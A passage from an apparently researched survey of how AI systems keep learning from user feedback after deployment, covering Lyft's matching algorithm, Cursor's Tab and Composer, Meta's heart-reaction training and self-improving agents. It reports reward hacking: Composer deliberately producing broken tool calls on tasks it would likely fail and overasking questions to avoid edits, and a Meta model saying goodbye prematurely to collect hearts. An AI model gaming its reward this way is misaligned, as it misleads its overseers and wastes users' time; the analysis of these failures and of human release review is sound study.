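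The algorithm keeps an estimate of how much a driver at a given place and time will go on to earn. Suppose the estimate for Oakland at 7 a.m. is $225. A driver there takes a $45 ride to San Francisco, where the estimate for the rest of the driver's shift is $200. The fare and the later earnings add up to $245 (ignoring a small discount for later earnings), $20 more than expected. If the learning rate is 0.1, the algorithm raises the Oakland estimate by a tenth of the difference, to $227. Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting requests and available drivers and chooses the set of matches with the greatest total gain in expected earnings. The algorithm then uses the results to update the estimates. Lyft built the estimates from simple sums over factors such as location and time because it considered deep neural networks too opaque for such a critical system.

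Lyft could not evaluate the algorithm with an ordinary A/B test, because using it for half of the users would have improved the spread of drivers around the city for the other half too, distorting the comparison. Instead, it ran switchback experiments, in which a whole region alternates between the old algorithm and the new one. In a simplified version of the design, one algorithm, chosen at random, runs in the first hour and the other runs in the next, then they swap a week later in the same hours. Most measurements took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so Lyft needed periods longer than four hours. It also discarded the data from around each switch.

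The experiments covered all of Lyft's regions and lasted about a month. The share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft then introduced the algorithm everywhere in late 2021. Azagirre and colleagues put the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year, but this number comes from Lyft's internal estimation models, and all but one of the researchers worked or had worked at Lyft. They also report that drivers gained, although their table of results has no figure for drivers' earnings, which the algorithm was built to raise.

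Lyft is unusual in letting such a system keep learning. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) observes that most developers train a reinforcement learning system, freeze it and retrain it when its performance declines. The paper argues that a system should keep learning if it still receives a reward after deployment and its environment is too complex to master in advance. This argument is strong for matching, where demand can change within an hour and a completed ride is close to what Lyft wants. It is weaker where the reward is a poor proxy for the developer's goal, because a system that keeps learning could also keep reward hacking.

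### Choosing among prompts, models and page text

A bandit can choose among any options that a company can score. The website builder Webflow sells a feature that does this for versions of a web page. According to Webflow's *AI-optimized optimizations overview*, the feature shifts traffic among the versions in real time, shows different versions to different kinds of visitors, and never settles on a fixed winner. Site owners can add or pause versions while it runs. The overview documents how the feature works, but the claim that it increases a site's conversions, meaning visitors who buy or sign up, is advertising unless measurements like MSN's support it.

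The same method could choose among system prompts or language models. An online shop might have the bandit choose among three prompts for its support assistant, or between a cheap model and an expensive one, with the cost subtracted from the reward. The main practical difference from a news page would be the delay in feedback. If the shop waits a week to see whether the customer writes again, the bandit learns nothing from a chat until then. A person could easily review each shift in traffic during that time.

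### Who writes the options

At Yahoo and MSN, the algorithm could show only articles that an editor had selected. This limited what any reader could see, but put much less of a limit on which articles went to which readers. With 20 articles and five groups of readers, there are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, ways to assign one article to each group. An editor who approves the 20 articles has not considered these assignments, and some may be objectionable even though every article is fine. For example, the algorithm might learn to show crime stories to readers in one district and business stories to everyone else.

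A bandit that chooses among prompts allows a wider range of outcomes than one that chooses among headlines. Someone at the shop has read the three prompts, but nobody has read the replies the model will write with them. The bandit then favors one prompt because of replies that the prompt's author never saw.

The limit loosens further if a language model writes the options. Suppose the news site has a model write 200 headlines for an article, lets a bandit test them, and gives the most-clicked ones back to the model as examples for the next batch. The site's staff influence the outcome only through the instructions to the model, the reward and any filter on the headlines. A headline that an editor would have rejected for misrepresenting the article might get the most clicks and become an example for the model to copy.

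A large pool is also harder to test. Li and colleagues warned that if software rather than editors chose the articles, there could be too many to test even with Yahoo's traffic. Suppose all 200 headlines have a true click rate of 5%, and the site shows each one to 100 visitors. There is about a 90% chance that at least one will get 11 or more clicks and look more than twice as good as it is. UCB would eventually correct the mistake by showing that headline to more people. But if the site fed the early leaders back to the model after this first round, the model would imitate headlines that had merely been lucky.

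The site could restore the editors' control by having one of them approve each headline before the bandit can use it. Approving 200 headlines would take perhaps half an hour. Prior approval would not work for Cursor Tab, which has no list of options to approve because its model writes each suggestion as the programmer types.

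## Retraining language models on what users do and say

When a model writes its own suggestions, a loop can improve it by changing its weights. Cursor has published accounts of two such loops, one for Tab and one for Composer, its model for longer coding tasks.

### Cursor Tab

Jain's simplified scheme gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence, so Tab should make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At a 40% chance, the expected reward is 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15, which is better than silence. At a 10% chance, it is 0.1 × 0.75 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.15, so Tab should not make the suggestion.

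The same arithmetic works for any threshold *c*. If the model gets a reward of 1 − *c* for an accepted suggestion and −*c* for a rejected one, it should show a suggestion when the chance of acceptance is above *c*. Programmers' reactions determine which suggestions clear the threshold, but the developer sets the threshold and therefore how many bad suggestions a programmer has to put up with for each good one.

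Tab's training never calculates the acceptance chance. It uses a policy gradient, a method that works out from a sample of actions how to adjust the weights so that the average reward rises. If a policy π with weights θ takes action *a* in situation *s* and receives reward *R*, the average reward *J* rises fastest in the direction

∇*J*(θ) = E[∇ log π(*a* | *s*, θ) · *R*(*s*, *a*)]

E is the average over the situations that arise and the actions the policy takes in them. The first factor is the adjustment that makes the action more likely. A positive reward applies this adjustment, and a negative reward reverses it.

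Suppose a single weight sets the probability *q* that Tab shows a certain suggestion, and *q* is 50%. When Tab shows the suggestion, the first factor is 1 − *q* = 0.5, so each acceptance contributes 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and each rejection contributes 0.5 × −0.25 = −0.125. When Tab shows nothing, the reward is 0, so the contribution is also 0. If programmers accept the suggestion one time in ten, the average contribution when Tab shows it is 0.1 × 0.375 − 0.9 × 0.125 = −0.075. Tab shows it on only half of requests, so the average over all requests is −0.0375, and training makes Tab show the suggestion less often.

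This calculation is only valid for on-policy data, meaning data collected from the current version of the model. Suppose several updates have reduced *q* to 10%, but Cursor keeps training on the old log, in which half of the requests got the suggestion. The correct gradient is now 0.1 × 0.9 × −0.15 = −0.0135, but the old log gives 0.5 × 0.9 × −0.15 = −0.0675, which is five times as large. A developer that recorded the original probabilities could correct for this, much as Microsoft's Decision Service does, but the correction gets noisier as the two versions differ more. It also can't recover how programmers would have reacted to suggestions that the old version never made.

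A developer that uses this method therefore has to release a model to train it further. When Jain described Tab in September 2025, Cursor needed one and a half to two hours to release a checkpoint and gather enough reactions to train on again, so it could update the model 12 to 16 times a day. If a reviewer spent a day on each checkpoint, Cursor could update the model only once a day.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the 28% is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so they were interrupted less without losing useful suggestions. For example, if the earlier accept rate was 30%, programmers would have accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70. In the same time, the new model would make 79 suggestions, of which they would accept 30 and reject 49.

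GitHub's May release of its own next-edit model made nearly the same trade-off, and engineers chose which model to release. Both companies were reporting on their own products, and their measurements may differ in detail, but an improvement of this size evidently does not require a new release every two hours.

### One cycle of Composer

Composer reads files, runs terminal commands and edits code across a project, so it can go wrong in far more ways than Tab. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes continued pretraining to improve the model's knowledge and coding ability, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated copies of a programmer's working environment. Cursor adds further training on real use, which it calls real-time RL.

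The cycle that Jackson and colleagues reported in March 2026 takes about five hours. The Cursor editor records how programmers respond to the current checkpoint, usually within an hour of an edit. Cursor's servers gather billions of tokens (words and fragments of words) from these sessions and turn them into rewards. The training software uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own benchmark of real programming work. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to people who use Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model, and the next cycle begins with their responses.

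Cursor has not published its reward signal, and Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, declined to describe it in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*. He did say that in real-time training, Cursor looks for signs that a user was happy or sad about a particular output. According to the interview, a full copy of the model takes up about a terabyte, but a training step changes it only slightly, so Cursor and its infrastructure supplier, Fireworks, send only the differences to servers around the world. The differences can be 20 times smaller than the full model, and the servers pause for about 30 seconds to load them.

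In an A/B test on Composer 1.5, an earlier version, real-time training raised the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and users' waiting time by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and the measures are closer to what programmers want than clicks on an accept button are. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the two smaller changes might be due to chance.

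The account also leaves unclear whether a person approves each release. "If the results are good, we deploy" could describe an engineer who reads the test results and decides, or a script that compares them with a threshold. A script is more likely, though not certain, because approving a release every five hours would require somebody to be on duty at night. Open-source software already exists for retraining and releasing a model automatically. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a system modeled on Cursor's, in which one component receives user interactions, a second computes rewards, and a third updates the model. Once a controller starts the process, it runs automatically and returns new weights to the live service. RLinf suggests trying the system first on users who have opted in to experiments.

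Cursor simulates some use even though it has so much real use to learn from. Cassano argues that users give useful feedback only on a model that is already good enough to use, so real-time training cannot create one from scratch. Real-time training also uses computers inefficiently, because keeping the data on-policy leaves much of the hardware idle while the company waits for users' reactions.

Simulation also gives more information per task. The model can attempt the same task 16 times, and the training software can compare each attempt with the average. If 12 attempts succeed, each success is only slightly better than average, but if only one succeeds, it is far better than average and training reinforces it strongly. A real programmer's request yields a single attempt, so the software can't distinguish success on an easy task from success on a hard one unless it pools a very large number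 of requests. Bizarre failures also do less harm in simulation, where they use up some computing time, than in the live product, where they waste hours of a customer's time.

### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Real-time training produced two cases of reward hacking in Composer. The first involved tool calls, the structured commands the model uses to open a file or run a program. Cursor originally dropped examples with malformed calls from the training data, which had the same effect as giving them a reward of 0.

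Suppose success earns 1 and failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of completing a task. An honest attempt has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. A broken tool call ends the attempt without a penalty, so training favors it on any task where the chance of success is below 50%. Composer began to produce broken calls deliberately on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and scoring them as failures. In this example, a broken call would then earn −1, which is worse than the −0.6 expected from an honest attempt.

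The second hack came from the part of the reward that depended on Composer's edits. Bad edits lowered the score, but a reply that only asked the programmer a question contained no edit to penalize. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward had no point at which another question became worse than an edit, so training kept pushing toward questions. Composer put off risky edits by asking for clarification, and edits became much less frequent. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilize the share of replies with edits.

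Both hacks work like silence in Cursor Tab. Staying silent earns a reward of 0, so the model can hold back a suggestion that would probably fail, as Cursor intends. Composer's reward unintentionally included two such actions. The training algorithm treats intended and unintended ones alike, so a developer has to check every action that avoids a penalty, including those that never reach the training data.

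Jackson and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to catch in real use than in simulation. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users have work to finish and will not tolerate cheating. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users' reactions also did not correct the second hack on their own, since a programmer who gets an unnecessary question will often just answer it. Employees who were watching a graph corrected the hack by rewriting the reward.

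Composer's tasks are becoming longer, and a programmer who checks on an agent every few hours judges a finished result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as a result. They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, each trained on that organization's own use. A test suite built for the general model might then miss a fault that only one customer's version has.

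### Learning from the code that users keep

A rejection in Cursor Tab shows that a suggestion was wrong, but not what the correct code would have been. The programmer usually types the correct code moments later. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this code to train a completion model for developers at Tencent Cloud.

Each time the editor requests a suggestion, Echo records the code immediately before and after the cursor. It then tracks changes to the code between those two points as the programmer types, accepts suggestions and makes corrections. When the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding code, Echo takes whatever is now between the two points as the correct answer. This is often much longer than a useful suggestion, so a second language model trims it to the part the programmer needed at the time of the request. Further automatic checks remove unreliable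 examples, and the completion model is trained to produce the trimmed code directly. The acceptance rate for its suggestions in live use rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

Because the model learns by imitating the programmer's code, it does not need fresh reactions to its own suggestions. Old logs stay useful, and the developer can retrain and review at any pace. Dong and colleagues call Echo a closed-loop system, meaning that users' corrections return to the training data. A person could still approve every release.

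The method lets users decide what counts as a correct answer. Dong and colleagues justify this by arguing that professional programmers are responsible for the outcome and will fix what is wrong. That seems reasonable for most code, but programmers can leave code in place without testing it. If a tired programmer accepts a suggestion with a subtle bug and moves on, the method treats the bug as part of a correct answer.

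### Learning from the next message

Chatbot users rarely press a feedback button, but they often give feedback in their messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 26.5% of the messages, the user tried again and included some feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, new attempts with feedback made up 83% of users' messages.

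Jin and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, call their approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. In its first form, a model receives its own unsatisfactory reply along with the user's follow-up and rewrites the reply. If a user answers a travel plan with "I don't have a car", the rewrite would use trains. Training then treats the rewrite as better than the original. It uses direct preference optimization, which adjusts the weights to increase

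log σ(β[log(π(*y*⁺)/π₀(*y*⁺)) − log(π(*y*⁻)/π₀(*y*⁻))])

where *y*⁺ is the rewrite, *y*⁻ is the original reply, π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, β is a constant and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The value rises when the rewrite becomes more likely than it was under the frozen copy, or when the original becomes less likely. The model also receives a persona, a short summary of the user's preferences that a language model has compiled from earlier conversations.

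The second form covers requests that received no feedback. The model writes 64 candidate replies, and a separate reward model scores them based partly on the user's persona. The highest-scoring reply becomes the preferred one in a training pair, and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one. A user who has often asked for statistics would thus push the model toward replies with numbers, even without complaining about the reply to this request.

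Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model judge new replies against those ChatGPT had given the same users. When each model was given a persona to work from, the starting model, a small version of Meta's Llama, won 31.3% of the comparisons. Training on rewrites raised this to 54.9%. A control model trained on replies it had regenerated without seeing the users' feedback reached 47.3%. About a third of the gain therefore came from what users said, and the rest from other parts of the procedure.

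Feedback helped little unless it was filtered. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that the reward model scored lower than the original, and applied a further quality filter. Without this filtering, the gain in the user-based test shrank from about 23 points to 2.5. They attribute the drop to harmful feedback, low-quality prompts and users who contradicted their own earlier requests. The setup may also have added noise, because they kept only the users' side of WildChat and had Llama regenerate the replies. A complaint could therefore refer to a fault in ChatGPT's answer that Llama's did not have.

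In ordinary preference training, the developer writes guidelines and pays annotators to rank replies by them. Here users' complaints replace the rankings, so the developer no longer decides case by case what a better reply looks like. The developer still chooses the reward model that filters the complaints, and keeps much of the control because the results depended heavily on that filter. The experiments used a fixed dataset, not a live product. Jin and colleagues believe that a continually updated model learning from its own conversations would gain much more.

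### Self-distillation from follow-ups

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares two sets of probabilities from the same model, without using the rewrites or the reward model. The first set comes from the original conversation. For the second, the researchers add the user's follow-up to the prompt, labeled as a future message that should guide the answer. They call the model with this extra information the hindsight policy.

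One of their examples asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that it should have said only yes or no. For each token *y*ᵢ of the reply *y*, the method calculates

*A*ᵢ = log [π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *o*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎) / π(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₍<ᵢ₎)]

where *x* is the conversation so far, *o* is the follow-up and *y*₍<ᵢ₎ is the part of the reply before that token. Suppose "YES" had a probability of 80% originally and 88% in hindsight. Its score is log 1.1, or about 0.1, so training changes it very little. If the comma had a probability of 60% originally and 3% in hindsight, its score is log 0.05, or about −3, and training makes it much less likely at that point. These scores take the place of the reward in the policy gradient. The process is called self-distillation, because the model with the extra information serves as teacher to the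 same model without it.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four small open models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected for signs of feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 follow-ups. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, improved on all five benchmarks in the main comparison. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which tests general helpfulness, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. Trained instead on the same number of randomly chosen conversations, it gained only 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and got slightly worse on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval from the selected conversations but lost 1.2 on the difficult prompts.

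The replies in these logs came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the data was off-policy and the method only approximated the calculation above. Imitating the logged replies worked far worse, cutting Qwen3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 37.9% to 18.9%, partly because the older models' answers were often poor. The follow-ups were useful because they showed which parts of an answer to avoid.

The researchers also used simulated users to test a live version, which updates the model as messages arrive. One simulated user preferred short, casual answers suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, the trained model beat its starting version more than 85% of the time, and after 200 more than 95%. When the preference was reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new one. Another language model played the user and judged the answers, so the test shows only that the weights can quickly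 follow a consistent preference, whereas real people are less consistent and may stop using the system.

Self-distillation gives the developer less control than Jin and colleagues' method does. Nobody specifies a reward, and the model's interpretation of the user's message determines which words to reinforce. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealized assumptions, this is equivalent to maximizing the user's hidden preferences, which a developer might not want for every user. They warn that the method cannot distinguish well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model toward unsafe behavior. It can reinforce ordinary mistakes too. If a user wrongly insists that 7 × 8 is 54 and the model tends to defer, the hindsight policy will favor the wrong answer, and training will store that error in the weights. Feedback can also teach a model to manipulate the people who give it.

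One remedy the researchers suggest is to put principles for interpreting feedback into the hindsight prompt. Cursor goes further by deciding what counts as a mistake and writing the feedback itself. Its *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes nearly the same technique, with much the same mathematics, for mistakes in long simulated tasks. If Composer calls a tool that does not exist, the training software inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools. The model with the hint then serves as teacher for that turn.

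The announcement focuses on simulated training and does not mention real-time RL, so it is unclear whether the five-hour cycle continued with the new version. Cursor's next step was also conventional. After SpaceX had bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training its first model from scratch.

### A version in which people run each round

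Meta has tested training on user reactions with the general public, but its staff ran each round of training. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used Love Reactions, the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose this signal after checking which reactions correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts among a new user's reactions was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-up. This correlation may arise because people who like the product both give hearts and return.

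Only about one reply in a thousand gets a heart, so Han and colleagues raised the share to 10% in a set of a million examples. They used this set to train a reward model, P[Love], to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the rate of hearts in live tests. They then trained three versions of a Llama model, each with a different weight on this reward but the same weights on rewards for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

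| Version | Weight on P[Love] | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version got about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. It also began to say goodbye to people who had not finished. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one. When a user typed something unclear, the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Han and colleagues report no visible reward hacking in the moderate version, although it used "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions.

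The main change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. In Jin and colleagues' sample of 5,000 WildChat users, by contrast, 84.5% preferred serious, formal and professional replies, and 4.9% preferred casual, friendly and humorous ones. The two products have different users, but a model trained on hearts also learns mostly from the conversations in which people give them, so somebody who came for help with a spreadsheet has little influence on it.

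Staff made decisions at every stage of this experiment. They picked the heart over the thumb, set the three weights, ran training for a day or two at a time, read the replies and recognized the goodbyes as a fault. Users supplied the reactions but did not decide how much these should count against helpfulness. Han and colleagues also suggest using P[Love] to automatically block releases that would reduce hearts, alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Without those other checks, this rule would have favored the aggressive version.

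### Tay and the large laboratories

The best-known failure of a public chatbot, Microsoft's Tay, predates all of these methods. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack by some of Tay's users. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which involves no learning, although many people remember it as a model that learned to be racist. The case is good evidence that people will attack a public chatbot, but weaker evidence about retraining.

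The companies behind the largest chatbots train on users' conversations. Under the terms in force in late 2025, OpenAI could use chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, and it excluded business customers' data by default. Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 so that it could train on chats from Free, Pro and Max accounts whose owners allowed it. Google used Gemini chats to improve its models if the user had left an activity setting on, and human reviewers read some of the chats. xAI trained on conversations with its chatbot, Grok, and let users opt out.

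These terms govern which data a company may use. They do not establish that any model updates itself, and the release practices of at least two of the companies suggest otherwise. Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model ID fixed. OpenAI tests candidate models and has staff try them, and people also approved the GPT‑4o update that made the model flattering. A chat from March may influence a model released in September. Many people will have examined that model before its release, but probably none of them will have seen the chat or be able to trace its effect.

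xAI has made the boldest public claim. It promoted Grok 4.20, a version from early 2026, as a model that would improve every week. A weekly schedule is much faster than the industry's usual one, but several arrangements could produce it. Engineers could edit the system prompt, train a new checkpoint on data they had selected, or let user reactions change the weights with no one checking the result. Even a careful reviewer can examine one checkpoint a week, so the pace alone gives no reason to think that people have dropped out. To count Grok as a closed loop, one would need to know what xAI records, how it computes the reward and who or what approves each release. Cursor has published part of this for Composer. For Grok, the promise of weekly improvement covers only the schedule.

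## Agents that improve from the results of their own tasks

The loops at Cursor and Meta learn from how users react to a model's output. An agent can also learn from whether its own actions worked. If it tries to restart a failed server and the server stays down, it has useful evidence even if nobody comments. The agent can benefit from that evidence later only if it changes its weights, its persistent state (such as its notes and tools), or both. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) divides agent learning the same way.

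Saving information after a task does not always help an agent with the next one. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. It adds that many memory tests check only whether an agent can recall facts from a fixed history, which does not show that the agent acts any better.

### Notes around a fixed model

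*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tests whether an agent with fixed weights does better when it keeps notes. The agent works for a simulated bank, and another language model plays the customer. The agent has to find the bank's rules in about 700 policy documents, and it succeeds if its actions leave the bank's database in the correct final state. It attempts each of 97 tasks four times, and makes all 97 first attempts before any second attempt.

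After each conversation, the agent gets feedback and writes one rule, such as "when a customer reports a stolen card, freeze it before ordering a new one". It can search these rules during later conversations. Some agents were told only whether they had succeeded, so after a failure they could record what to avoid but not what to do. Other agents also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure.

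| Model | Feedback | Success rate | Tasks solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | None, no notes | 6.4% | 13 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure | 10.3% | 16 of 97 |
| Mistral Large | Success or failure, plus corrections | 17.0% | 32 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None, no notes | 24.8% | 40 of 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Success or failure, plus corrections | 39.7% | 62 of 97 |

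A verdict of success or failure is a single bit of information, and how much an agent can learn from it depends on which verdict it is. If ten sequences of actions look equally plausible and one is right, a success identifies the right one, but a failure still leaves nine. A correction identifies the right one whether the agent succeeded or failed. The results fit this explanation. Of the 84 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without notes, it solved five with verdicts alone and 22 with corrections.

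After solving a task, the agent with verdicts alone solved it again on the next attempt 88% of the time, compared with 65% for the agent with corrections. This may be because Mistral Large could sometimes solve 11 of the 16 tasks solved with verdicts alone without notes, whereas most of the tasks solved with corrections were harder.

The notes seem to have helped only when the same situation came up again. When the agent first attempted the later tasks, its memory already held rules from most of the earlier ones, yet its success rate on first attempts was about the same as without notes. The feedback in the test was always correct, while a real customer may report success too early or not at all. Tablan and colleagues ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes Spark, the memory system they tested.

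Notes can also pass from one model to another. Mistral Large's success rate was 28.9% when it read Claude Sonnet 5's rules without adding any of its own, compared with 17.0% when it used its own notes. Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 31.4% by reading Mistral Large's rules. A business could therefore replace its model and keep both the good and bad lessons the old one had learned.

Spark's software manages the notes without human help. It rejects malicious or low-value notes, merges duplicates, removes outdated notes and writes new ones that summarize groups of old ones. In the experiment, the agent also couldn't save anything in the middle of a conversation, because it might have saved a mistake it was confident about. Careless maintenance can also lose information. Tablan and colleagues cite a study by Zahn and Chana in which compressing an agent's memory lost 60% of the facts and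 some of the rules on how the agent should behave.

### Skills, tools and workflows

An agent can save a procedure as well as a rule about when to use it. Suppose the server agent finds that it must clear a certain server's disk before the server will restart. The agent could write a skill, which is a document that explains the procedure, or a tool, which is a program that clears the disk and restarts the server. It could also change its workflow, the order in which it carries out its steps, so that it always checks the disk first.

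The model reads a skill each time and can adapt it or ignore it. A tool runs the same code every time, so it is faster and more consistent, but it repeats any flaw in that code. Changing a workflow can affect every task, including tasks unlike the one that prompted the change.

Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, builds a library of small, reusable programs. Agent Workflow Memory extracts workflows from successful attempts. Trace2Skill combines the records of many attempts into a single skill document, and AutoSkill keeps successive versions of each skill as the agent revises it. The systems of this kind that Tablan and colleagues review use either another language model or a separate set of test tasks to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

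The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, an agent that rewrites its own tools while fixing a software problem. A person could approve the result but would have to interrupt the work to approve the tools. If the agent discards the tools afterward, they cannot affect later tasks. If it keeps them, reviewing the finished software is not enough, because a tool that caused no trouble on one task may be unsafe on the next.

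### Moving lessons into the weights

An agent can use only a limited number of notes, because they take up space in the text that the model reads before it acts. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that collects lessons as text, then trains the model to act on them without reading them.

In the first stage, the deployed model attempts tasks, then reads the record of each attempt and adds what it learned to a growing list. In the second stage, a frozen copy of the model gets the list in its prompt and acts as the teacher. The model being trained sees the same situations without the list, and training adjusts its weights until its probabilities match the teacher's. For each token, training reduces

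Σ π(*y*) log[π(*y*)/π₀(*y* | *e*)]

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the teacher, *e* is the list of lessons and the sum runs over the possible tokens *y*. The company then deploys the trained model, which collects new records for the next round.

One of the two test environments was Frozen Lake, a game in which the player must cross a grid without falling into holes. The model is not given the rules. Suppose the model has a hole on its right and safe ice on its left, and is equally likely to go either way. The teacher, given the lesson "avoid squares marked H", goes left 90% of the time. The sum is then 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51, and it falls to zero once the model also goes left 90% of the time.

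Success rates rose over successive rounds in both games, and by the third round in Frozen Lake the model's answers were about 70% as long as at the start. The method needs no reward, because the model draws its lessons from the game's text descriptions of what happened. The models were small, with at most eight billion weights, and simple games give much clearer feedback than most real work. The list of lessons is convenient to review before training, because a person could still read and correct it in plain language rather than only test what the trained model does.

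*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of training with ordinary rewards. The system works with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer. A server answers the agent's requests and records each session. A separate judge model uses the user's next message, or the output of a program the agent ran, to rate the agent's previous action as good (+1), bad (−1) or neither (0). The judge votes several times, and the majority vote becomes the reward.

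The judge also looks for a correction. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the judge turns this into a short hint, and the same model with the hint in its prompt becomes the teacher. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the user's whole message in much the same way. When there are several possible hints, Wang and colleagues prefer the one that keeps the teacher's likely next words closest to the model's own. They also limit the size of each token's score. In the earlier example of a comma whose probability falls from 60% to 3%, the score of −3 would become −1.

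The tests used three simulated users who asked for help with schoolwork. A student wanted answers that did not look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The system trained after every 16 examples. The table gives the average number of sessions before the agent met a user's preference in its first reply three times in a row. Mem0 is a memory system that does not change the model's weights.

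| Simulated user | OpenClaw-RL, one model for all three | OpenClaw-RL, a separate model for each | Mem0, separate memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 19.2 | 13.4 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 11.8 | 16.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.0 | 15.8 |
| Average | 10.3 | 15.0 | 15.1 |

Training the weights was clearly faster than keeping notes, but only when the users shared a model. With a separate model for each user, the two methods' averages were almost equal, and the student would have done better with notes. Sharing also means that each user's reactions change the weights of the model the others use. The student wanted to hide the use of AI, which a school or a model developer might not want to support. The agent learned to help with this anyway, because the judge scored the user's reaction and not whether the request was acceptable.

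An agent at work usually meets each situation only once, so a developer cannot compare 16 attempts at it as Cursor does in simulation. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gets more from each attempt by training on it several times. The system stores each attempt and its reward in a buffer. A training program repeatedly draws random examples from the buffer and updates a LoRA adapter attached to the model. The server loads the updated adapter while it continues to answer requests. After a set number of updates, the system discards an example because the model now differs too much from the version that produced it.

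The test used 100 scenarios in which an attacker, also a language model, tried to get a model with eight billion weights to break its instructions. The attacker adapted as the model improved. Without training, the model followed its instructions 27.2% of the time, and adding earlier examples to its prompt did not help (24.1%). The best of three training methods raised this to 75.2%. The model trained with that method averaged 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet reached in training, so it had learned more than the answers to particular attacks.

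Results depended heavily on how many times the system reused each example. With one of the other training methods, performance improved as the limit rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50. An operator who set this limit badly could damage a live model, and would need to notice the damage and restore an older adapter. Fallah and colleagues call their system a prototype. Its reward came from a checker that tested whether the model had followed its instructions, and many real tasks have no such checker.

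### An agent that edits its own code

Most of an agent is ordinary software, including the instructions to the model, the tools and the code that decides what to do next. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improved this software while its language models stayed fixed.

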